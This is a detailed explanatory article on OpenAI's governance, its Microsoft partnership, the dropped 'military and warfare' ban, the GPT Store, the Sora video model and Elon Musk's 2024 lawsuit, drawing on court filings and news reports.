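# OpenAI, January to March 2024: Policy Changes, Sora and Musk's Lawsuit

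## OpenAI at the start of 2024

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. Between January 10 and March 8, 2024, it removed the words "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses, opened a store for customized versions of ChatGPT, and previewed Sora, a model that turns written descriptions into video. During the same period, Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued the company, and its board closed an outside inquiry into the November 2023 firing of its chief executive, Sam Altman.

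Much of the dispute over these events stems from OpenAI's unusual corporate structure. A charity, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. The charity's directors owed their duty to humanity, yet the business depended on money and computers from Microsoft, which expected a return.

### The nonprofit and the capped-profit company

Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. According to *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), they were worried about Google and did not want a business with shareholders to be the first to build artificial general intelligence. Google owned DeepMind, then the leading company trying to do so. *Not for Private Gain* is an open letter by former employees, legal scholars and nonprofit groups who opposed a later plan to restructure OpenAI, but it quotes OpenAI's own documents.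 The founding announcement described OpenAI's goal as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, as amended in 2020, rule out "the private gain of any person". Donors gave the nonprofit $130.5 million.

A charity of this kind has no owners. Its directors must pursue the purpose in its articles. If OpenAI's directors do not, the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it holds its assets, can act against them. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is loose, because the Charter contains no list of tasks, no test, and no rule about who decides whether a system qualifies.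 OpenAI also promised in the Charter to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead. It warned that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research in future.

By 2019 donations could no longer fund OpenAI's plans. The strongest AI systems needed ever more computing power, and OpenAI (2019) expected to invest billions of dollars in the coming years. As a nonprofit, it could not sell shares in itself, so it announced a new company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money and give employees a stake. The company limited what both groups could earn, so OpenAI called it a "capped-profit" company. Each investor negotiated a cap in advance. In the first round the cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later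 rounds. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. A cap of 100 times would matter only after an enormous success, but OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. The nonprofit was the general partner, which manages a partnership, while investors and employees were limited partners, who share in the returns without running the business. All the limited partners signed agreements that put the company's duty to the Charter ahead of their own stakes, even if they lost everything they had in it. Large purple boxes at the start of the paperwork emphasized this. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at once, and those who did could not vote on matters where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict, such as payouts.

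The caps were still in force in early 2024, but OpenAI wrote that it "may update our implementation as the world changes". It did so in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company replaced the capped interests with ordinary stock in a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must advance a stated mission and consider the interests of others besides its shareholders. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the stock and keeps control through special voting rights.

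OpenAI's business had changed faster than its structure. OpenAI LP started with about 100 staff and intended to concentrate on new technology, "not commercial products". Four years later, OpenAI was selling subscriptions to ChatGPT and access to GPT-4, then its most advanced model. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) still presented the structure as protecting the public. He told senators that the nonprofit fully controlled the business, that binding commitments capped the business's profits, and that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". He added that a majority of the directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity.

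That arrangement depended heavily on a few people. Musk left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 it had eight members, five of them from outside the company. By November 2023 it had six, and only three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The other three were Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

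### Microsoft's license and the AGI exclusion

In July 2019, four months after it introduced OpenAI LP, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider through Azure. Brockman, who wrote the announcement, said that the obvious way to cover OpenAI's costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". OpenAI would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for turning them into products.

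Microsoft added $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz's (2026) report from the trial of Musk's claims in Oakland, California. Much of the 2023 investment was computing power. Fortune (2023), citing people familiar with the deal, reported that Microsoft would receive nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until it reached a fixed cap. When OpenAI (2023) announced the investment, it stressed that it was still a capped-profit company governed by the nonprofit.

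The size of Microsoft's expected return became public only at the trial. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that planning documents from early 2023 contained a target of $92 billion. That is about seven times the $13 billion Microsoft put in and far below the 100 times open to the first investors, which is consistent with what OpenAI had said in 2019 about later rounds. According to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*, the target was to rise with inflation and by a further 20 percent a year from 2025 until Microsoft had received it. At 20 percent a year, $92 billion grows to about $191 billion in four years. The longer OpenAI took to pay, the more Microsoft could collect before any surplus from its share reached the nonprofit. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive,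 responded in court that the return could just as well have been zero or negative.

OpenAI and Microsoft have both denied that Microsoft's investment gave it control of OpenAI. Altman told the Senate that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control OpenAI. Nadella testified in 2026 that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control of the company, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026).

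OpenAI also wrote on its website that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and that such a system fell outside Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Microsoft could therefore use and sell OpenAI's models as long as they counted as "pre-AGI". Once the board declared a system to be AGI, Microsoft would have no right to it, and the nonprofit would decide what to do with it. Gizmodo remarked in November 2023 that the decision might fall to a board of six people.

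OpenAI's contract with Microsoft may have limited the directors' freedom to decide when AGI had been reached, although the public wording suggests that they had full discretion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a December 2024 report by the news site The Information about the 2023 agreement, which the companies had not published. Under that agreement, according to documents that OpenAI gave to investors, AGI would be reached only when OpenAI had systems capable of earning the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. The $92 billion target that emerged at the trial makes the report more believable, since Microsoft's return alone would account for most of the total. If the report is right, the contract's test was quite different from the Charter's, because a system that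 could outperform people at most jobs would still fall within Microsoft's license if it could not yet earn that much.

The exclusion lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI announced that Microsoft's rights would now cover models built after AGI, and that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI announced further changes (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps a license through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. Willison read this as the end of the AGI clause.

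### The firing and return of Sam Altman, November 17 to 22, 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. OpenAI (2023) said publicly, without giving an example, that a board review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his position as chairman but was to stay on as an employee. The four remaining directors were Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner.

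Brockman announced the same day that he was leaving, and reports followed of three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Murati also pressed for Altman and Brockman to come back, and that Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, took over as interim chief executive on Sunday, November 19.

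On Monday, November 20, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team, as Sportskeeda reported. Deliso (2024), in *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board*, reported for ABC News that nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter that called on the board to resign and to bring Altman back. Microsoft's offer gave the staff more leverage because it was not limited to the two founders. Altman later thanked Microsoft's executives for having been "ready to welcome all of us" if the effort to return had failed. The directors had the legal right to choose a chief executive, and Microsoft had no vote to stop them, but they had little real control over the company when its whole staff could leave for its main investor. The directors gave way within days.

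Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board, according to PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023). The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, according to DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023). D'Angelo was the only one of the six earlier directors to keep his seat. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Taylor testified at the 2026 trial that the outgoing board had technically appointed its successors, California Insider reported, so the handover followed the nonprofit's own procedure even if the directors acted under pressure.

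A week later, Altman and Taylor told staff the terms in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Taylor would chair the board, and Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on it, more than it had when Altman testified to the Senate. Taylor also promised a review of what had happened, overseen by an independent committee of the board. Its members were Taylor and Summers, who had both joined the board under the deal that restored Altman. On December 8, Taylor announced that they had chosen two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, to conduct the review. As 2024 began, Altman was running OpenAI under a three-member board, and the public still had no detailed explanation of why the earlier directors had dismissed him.

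### January to March 2024

- **January 10:** OpenAI publishes new usage policies, its rules on what customers may do with its models, and opens the GPT Store.
- **February 15:** OpenAI previews Sora.
- **February 29:** Musk sues OpenAI, Altman and Brockman.
- **March 5:** OpenAI publishes its reply to Musk, along with emails from its early years.
- **March 8:** OpenAI announces the end of the WilmerHale review. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo join the board, and Altman returns to it.

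## The military clause, the GPT Store and Sora

### The end of the ban on "military and warfare"

When OpenAI dropped "military and warfare" from its banned uses on January 10, 2024, the changelog for its rewritten usage policies mentioned only that they were clearer and gave "more service-specific guidance". The deletion came to light through The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024), which also gives the wording of both versions. Applied to four kinds of military work, they lead to different results:

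| | Before January 10, 2024 | From January 10, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | No use of the service "to harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example |
| Designing a weapon | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| A cyberdefense tool for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Unclear | Allowed |
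| Procurement paperwork for the armed forces | Unclear | Allowed |
| Intelligence analysis that feeds targeting | Not allowed | Unclear |

The old text listed "military and warfare" among physically dangerous activities, so it was unclear whether it banned all work for an army or only work that put people at risk. A program that finds security holes in software, or a form for ordering boots, broke the rule only under the first reading. Analysis for targeting was banned under both, since it is military work and people can die as a result. Under the new text, an analyst who uses a model to sort surveillance reports is not developing or using a weapon, though the work may help someone else decide where to aim one. OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, would not tell The Intercept whether the rule against harm covered all military use.

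OpenAI changed the policy mainly because it wanted to take on some national security work. It was already helping DARPA develop tools to secure open-source software used in critical infrastructure, according to a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* (2024), and it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" use allowed this. That was a fair point about the DARPA project, but OpenAI could have written an exception for defensive or clerical work and kept the rest of the ban. Instead, it also gave up the clear rule against helping with targeting.

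Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the shift from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development, narrowly defined. She thought it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to a warfighting system while denying any part in the use of weapons, because a weapon depends on the command and control systems around it.

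Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, had written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risks of military use. She objected that the new policy put legality ahead of safety. Much of warfare is lawful, but language models can produce false and biased output, and she expected their use in war to add to civilian casualties. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, pointed to the use of AI to target civilians in Gaza and asked how OpenAI would enforce such vague language. Enforcement had been uncertain under the old rule too, since in 2023 OpenAI was unwilling to tell The Intercept whether it would apply the ban to the Pentagon.

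The Pentagon could get access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft while the ban was in force. In June 2023 Microsoft opened GPT-4 and GPT-3 to customers of its government cloud service, which included the Defense Department. An official at the Defense Technical Information Center, which gathers and shares military research, confirmed that the center would experiment with the models, according to Bloomberg News' *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI's GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023). In March 2026 WIRED, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Pentagon had run such experiments in 2023. Microsoft replied that the service was subject to Microsoft's own terms, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* (2026). If those were the only terms that applied, OpenAI's ban did not cover customers who used its models through Microsoft,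 and the Pentagon broke no rule.

### OpenAI's military work after the change

In August 2024 Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir partnered with US defense and intelligence agencies to provide AI services in classified settings. GPT-4 was central to the partnership, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024). In mid-2025 OpenAI got its own Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In them, OpenAI and three competitors agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". That work went far beyond the cybersecurity project OpenAI had cited eighteen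 months earlier.

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its models on classified networks. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI announced that the department could not use the models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language that OpenAI published is looser. It permits "all lawful purposes" and forbids the models to direct autonomous weapons independently only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

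OpenAI's better argument is the technical one that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, whereas its models run only in the cloud. The company also controls the safety filters and has its own security-cleared staff involved in the work. On March 2 it added a clause that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from commercial sources. The Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

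How far OpenAI will relax its filters for the military is in dispute. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". Khlaaf, by then chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, took this to mean few or no safeguards. OpenAI replied that the document was a draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but not that OpenAI agreed to it. The matching section of the February 27 agreement could settle the question, but the government blacked out its text.

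OpenAI answered the question about targeting in July 2026, when it published principles for national security work. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", but they need "heightened scrutiny" when a system automates much of the process or bears directly on a decision to use force. The principles also leave room for offensive military operations and apply to the existing Pentagon work, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). Suchman was therefore right that the narrower wording of 2024 left space for work close to the use of weapons, and OpenAI later said that it might do such work.

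The rules have become stricter for ordinary customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban "weapons development, procurement, or use" and any national security, law enforcement or intelligence purpose that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved. All four uses in the table, including the paperwork, therefore need OpenAI's permission. But OpenAI can grant chosen partners exceptions to its bans case by case. The public policy in 2023 made clear that OpenAI ruled out helping an army fight, but whether it does so now depends on approvals and contracts that are mostly secret.

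### The GPT Store

The GPT Store opened on the same day as the policy rewrite. A GPT here is a version of ChatGPT that a user has customized with their own instructions, files and tools, without writing code. OpenAI had introduced the feature two months earlier, and users had made more than 3 million GPTs, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* (2024). OpenAI did not say how many of these were in the store.

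To list a GPT in the store, a builder had to make it available to everyone and verify a name or a website. OpenAI checked GPTs against its usage policies with automated and human review, and users could report any that broke the rules. Early featured GPTs included a hiking-trail guide from AllTrails and a coding tutor from Khan Academy. Only paying customers could use the store at first. OpenAI promised to start a revenue program in the first quarter of 2024, which would first pay builders in the United States based on how much people used their GPTs. It did not announce a rate or the criteria for payment when the store opened.

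Felix told The Intercept that OpenAI wanted principles that were "easy to remember and apply", especially now that everyday users could build GPTs, and gave "Don't harm others" as an example. Casual builders are more likely to follow a short rule than a long policy. This explains the shorter document better than it explains the removal of "military and warfare", which was already easy to remember. The Intercept also found borderline cases in the store, with signs that US military personnel were already using custom GPTs to speed up paperwork.

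### How Sora makes a video

On February 15, 2024, OpenAI previewed Sora, which could generate up to a minute of high-definition video from a written description. Earlier systems usually worked with short clips of one standard size, such as four seconds at 256 by 256 pixels. OpenAI outlined the method in a technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024).

Video contains too much data for a model to process pixel by pixel, so one network first compresses it in width, height and time into a smaller grid of numbers that keeps the essentials of the picture. OpenAI then cuts this grid into spacetime patches, small blocks that each cover part of the frame over a short span of time. Sora processes these patches much as a language model processes tokens, the pieces of words it uses to build text.

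OpenAI published no sizes for any of this, so the figures in this example are invented. If the network compresses a clip of 64 frames, each 256 by 256 pixels, by a factor of 8 in each spatial direction and 4 in time, the result is a grid of 32 by 32 by 16. Dividing that grid into patches that measure 2 by 2 in space and 1 in time gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 patches, each representing 16 by 16 pixels over four frames. Without compression, there would be 1,048,576 patches of the same size. Compression matters because Sora is a transformer, the type of network behind the GPT models, and a standard transformer compares every patch with every other. With 256 times as many patches, it would make about 65,000 times as many comparisons.

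Sora is a diffusion model, which means it learns to remove noise. During training, it receives patches mixed with random noise, along with a text caption, and learns to predict the clean originals. To make a video, it starts with patches of pure noise and cleans them over many steps, guided by the user's description. A decoder then turns the finished patches into pixels. The arrangement of the starting patches sets the shape of the output, so the same model can produce widescreen video, vertical video or a still image.

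OpenAI trained Sora on videos in their original proportions, while a comparison version trained on square crops sometimes generated videos with the subject partly outside the frame. OpenAI also had another model write detailed captions for every training video, because this made Sora follow descriptions more closely. When a user types a short request, a GPT model expands it into a detailed description like those captions.

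OpenAI stated that the report did not include "model and implementation details", which another laboratory would need to reproduce Sora. It also did not identify the training videos. It gave no reason for these omissions, and Musk attacked this sort of secrecy in his lawsuit two weeks later. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is much more than a text-to-video generator* (2024) reports that some outsiders, including Jim Fan of the chipmaker Nvidia, suspected from the results that OpenAI had used scenes from Unreal Engine 5, software for making video games. One clue was a car that raised dust only behind it, as cars do in games.

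### The "world simulator" claim

OpenAI's report on Sora presents larger video models as "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". The launch announcement, *Sora* (2024), calls the ability to understand the real world an important milestone on the way to AGI.

The evidence was abilities that OpenAI had not built in but that appeared as it trained Sora at a larger scale. When the camera moved, people and objects kept their places in three-dimensional space. They often remained in the scene after something had blocked them from view. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man who bit into a burger left a bite mark in it. If a description mentioned Minecraft, Sora could generate scenes from the game and control the player in them.

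But OpenAI also admitted that Sora got basic physics wrong. Glass did not shatter properly, objects appeared from nowhere, and a person could bite a cookie and leave it whole. Eating was thus among both Sora's successes and its failures, and OpenAI did not report how often Sora got it right. A few selected videos can prove that a model sometimes gets something right, but a simulator has to be right nearly every time, because its users want to learn what would happen and cannot check each answer against reality.

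In *Sora: The Explorer*, the newsletter Cybernetic Forests objected to the report's title, comparing it to "calling cinema a world simulator". A film can show a convincing car crash without anyone calculating the forces involved. The comparison is a little unfair to Sora, which must have learned some regularities of the world to keep hidden objects in existence, since nobody programmed it to do so. Still, getting dependable predictions from models that make plausible video has proved hard. Two years later, *ORV 4D Occupancy-centric Robot Video Generation* (2026), a paper on video models for training robots, found that they still "fall short of serving as reliable simulators". Such models have to show the result of a particular robot movement, but their videos often did not match the movement or stay consistent over time.

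OpenAI's later assessment was more modest than the title. *Sora 2 is here* (2025) called the first Sora "the GPT‑1 moment for video", comparing it to OpenAI's 2018 language model, an early step that few people outside the field noticed.

### From preview to shutdown

In February 2024 the public could watch Sora's videos but could not make any. OpenAI gave access to red teamers, who try to make a system produce harmful output before its release, and to selected artists, designers and filmmakers. The red teamers were specialists in areas such as misinformation, hateful content and bias. For a later product, OpenAI planned a filter to reject requests for extreme violence, sexual content, celebrities' likenesses or other people's intellectual property, and a second system to check every frame before the user saw it. It was also building a tool to recognize Sora's videos and intended to label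 the files with data about their origin.

OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers in December 2024. Sora 2, which could generate speech and sound effects, followed on September 30, 2025, along with an app that let people put themselves into short videos and share them. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), but by January downloads had fallen 45 percent. The app also alarmed Hollywood, AP (2026) reported, but Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in AI videos and invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

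On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. It wanted to concentrate its staff and computing power on fewer products, and Sora used a great deal of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. The Disney deal ended before any money had changed hands. Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped its plans for video inside ChatGPT. The app and website closed on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* (2026) gives September 24 as the last day for developers who had built Sora into their own software.

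The research behind the "world simulator" claim continued after the product ended. OpenAI told Axios that the Sora team would keep working on simulating the world, now to advance robotics. The video generator may also return. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* (2026) reported in October on a plan to bring it back.

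## Musk's lawsuit and the emails OpenAI published

On February 29, 2024, two weeks after the Sora preview, Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He had co-chaired OpenAI with Altman from its founding until February 2018. In his *Complaint* (2024), he wrote that he had also come up with its name, paid for its first office and persuaded Sutskever to leave Google for it. He argued that he had done all this in return for promises that OpenAI broke in 2023.

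### The alleged Founding Agreement

According to Musk, he, Altman and Brockman agreed in 2015 that OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for the benefit of humanity, not for shareholders' profit. He said they also agreed that it would be open source, publishing its technology for others to use. It could hold something back for safety, but not for commercial reasons. Musk called these promises the Founding Agreement. He had no signed contract with that name, so he pieced the agreement together from other documents.

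One was the certificate of incorporation that OpenAI filed in Delaware on December 8, 2015. It supports the first promise by dedicating the charity's property "irrevocably" to its purposes and ruling out private gain. Its support for the second is weaker. It states that OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and "when applicable" lets OpenAI decide when to do so. The certificate does not make safety the only acceptable reason for secrecy. It is also a state filing signed by OpenAI's incorporator, not a contract with a donor.

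Musk's other main document was an email exchange from June 2015. Altman proposed a laboratory that would create "the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Musk replied, "Agree on all." The exchange shows that the two men shared a plan, but the passages Musk quoted do not mention open source. A month earlier, Altman had also suggested that staff could get "startup-like compensation if it works", so the founders had considered large individual rewards from the beginning.

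Musk alleged three breaches, all in 2023: OpenAI had licensed GPT-4 exclusively to Microsoft, kept the model's design and training secret while charging for access, and given Microsoft a seat on the nonprofit's board, by which he meant the non-voting observer. He contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier conduct. It had released GPT-2 in full and published a detailed paper on GPT-3, even though it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in 2020. By this account OpenAI had kept its word until 2023, and that date became very important when the case later turned on deadlines.

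Musk compared himself to someone who donates to protect the Amazon rainforest and then finds that the charity has set up a logging company. He also warned that other startups would copy OpenAI by funding research with tax-deductible donations and then moving the results into a business. The tax argument is weaker, because OpenAI's donors did not become its owners. Musk had no stake in the capped-profit company, and Microsoft got its share by investing, not donating.

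### The five claims and the request for a ruling on AGI

| Claim | What Musk had to prove |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | He and OpenAI made an agreement, he kept his side of it, and OpenAI broke it and harmed him |
| Promissory estoppel | OpenAI made him a clear promise, he reasonably relied on it when he donated, and only enforcing it would prevent injustice |
| Breach of fiduciary duty | OpenAI had a duty to him as a donor to use his gifts for their intended purpose, and did not |
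| Unfair business practices | OpenAI raised donations under a false pretense about how it would use them |
| Accounting | OpenAI held financial records that he needed to find out what had become of his gifts |

Only the first claim required a contract, though all five relied on the same account of what OpenAI had promised. Musk wanted the court to make OpenAI keep publishing its research and to stop it from using the nonprofit's assets to benefit Altman, Brockman or Microsoft financially. He also asked for repayments and damages, and said he would give any damages to charity.

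Musk's most unusual request was for a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI. Microsoft's license covered only pre-AGI technology, so the ruling would have excluded GPT-4, which Microsoft had already built into its Office software. It would also have kept OpenAI's board from deciding whether GPT-4 was AGI. Musk thought the board had strong reasons to delay declaring AGI.

Musk's evidence was GPT-4's exam results, such as a score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, and a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers wrote that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. This was not enough to meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter, because passing exams made up of set questions does not prove that a system can do most jobs on its own. Musk used a looser definition, "intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human", but OpenAI denied that GPT-4 met even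 that. Microsoft was not a defendant, so the court probably could not have taken away its rights.

### The emails of March 5

On March 5, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two other OpenAI co-founders answered with a blog post that quoted Musk's old emails (OpenAI, 2024).

The earliest email was about fundraising. In late 2015 Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". By OpenAI's count, he gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. The email shows that Musk offered far more than he gave, but it has no bearing on what OpenAI could do with the money it received.

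OpenAI's figure fits the one in the complaint, where Musk put his donations at more than $44 million. The usual figure at the later trial was $38 million, which appears in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a 2026 ruling by the federal judge in the case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. That total includes $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million in office rent, so rent does not explain the gap. Nearly all of the difference comes from 2016 and 2017, for which Musk claimed about $35 million and the judge's figures imply about $28 million. The reason is unclear, but $38 million is the safer number because she listed it among facts that neither side disputed.

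OpenAI then described the 2017 talks but quoted no emails from them. It said Musk agreed with the other founders that donations would not be enough and that the next step was a for-profit company, but he wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. He withheld funding during the talks, and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries. The others refused his terms because they did not want one person to control OpenAI.

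Brockman's private notes from September 2017, which came out in the federal case, support the post's claim about control. He wrote that accepting "Elon's terms" would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Musk therefore does not seem to have regarded a for-profit company as a betrayal in itself. The post did not establish whether he ever accepted one that the others would run.

In early February 2018 Musk forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", with the carmaker's profits paying for the research. Musk called this "exactly right". Tesla is a company with shareholders, so the email is hard to reconcile with a firm agreement to keep AGI out of such companies' hands. OpenAI said that he wanted a merger, but the quoted words could also mean that Tesla would fund a separate laboratory. In December 2018, after he had left, Musk wrote that OpenAI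 needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He clearly doubted that donations would be enough, but that does not mean he approved of the company OpenAI set up three months later.

The last exchange did the most damage to Musk's case on open source. Sutskever had told him that it would make sense to become "less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from the results, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered, "Yup." This made it hard for him to maintain that OpenAI had promised to publish everything. He could still argue that he had accepted secrecy for the sake of safety and not to protect Microsoft's sales, because Sutskever gave no reason in the quoted passage. Musk's reply also did not concern the other promise, that OpenAI would not work for private profit.

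### What Altman and Brockman told Musk in 2017

OpenAI's post did not include an exchange that Musk had quoted in his complaint. On September 20, 2017, during the argument over control, he told the others to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would no longer fund OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was a fool paying for their startup. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director who worked for Musk.

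This exchange is better evidence for Musk than anything from 2015, because he attached a condition to his money and the others responded to it. But they expressed enthusiasm for the structure, which is not the same as promising to keep it forever. Musk had also given most of his total contribution by then. After he left the board, he paid only for the office, which cost just under $10 million.

Brockman's notes made the assurances look worse. In November 2017, after a meeting with Musk, he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", a type of for-profit company with a social mission. He did not want to say that they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He added that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt" and that Musk could correctly say "we weren't honest with him in the end". In another entry he asked,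 "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

The notes show that Brockman knew then that Musk might be relying on something untrue. They are weaker evidence of a settled plan to deceive him, because they record only Brockman's thinking during a quarrel, and OpenAI did not announce its for-profit company until sixteen months later. In January 2018 Brockman was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit.

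None of this was public in March 2024. *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024), which OpenAI's lawyers filed the day after the blog post, states that "there is no Founding Agreement, or any agreement at all with Musk". The lawyers argued that the certificate and the emails contained no promises to him, and that he had not alleged that his donations depended on "a specific business plan". Their argument about the missing contract was strong, but the one about the donations was weaker, because Musk had written in the complaint that he gave "on the condition that OpenAI would remain a non-profit". They also told the court that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents, would show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his own control. Discovery later produced Brockman's notes as well.

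### From a contract to a charitable trust

Musk withdrew the state suit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court on August 5. In November he added Microsoft as a defendant. His main claim was now breach of charitable trust, which did not require him to prove that OpenAI had signed a contract with him. A charitable trust can arise when someone gives money to a charity for a specific purpose, and the charity must then use the money for that purpose.

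A general gift does not create a charitable trust. Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* reports that Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that money for a hospital's research into a particular disease creates a trust, but money for the hospital's general use does not. Musk said that he had given for the safe development of open-source AI for humanity's benefit. OpenAI replied that his gifts were general support. It also argued that a donor could not enforce a charitable trust, which is mainly the job of the state's attorney general, but the judge ruled that Musk could.

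In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's planned restructuring while the case went on. Whether Musk's gifts had created a trust "remains a toss-up", she wrote, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she sent to trial the claims of breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). She dismissed two claims against Microsoft but kept a third, that it had knowingly helped OpenAI commit the breach of trust. The fraud claims never reached the jury. It considered only breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment and the remaining claim against Microsoft, according to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*.

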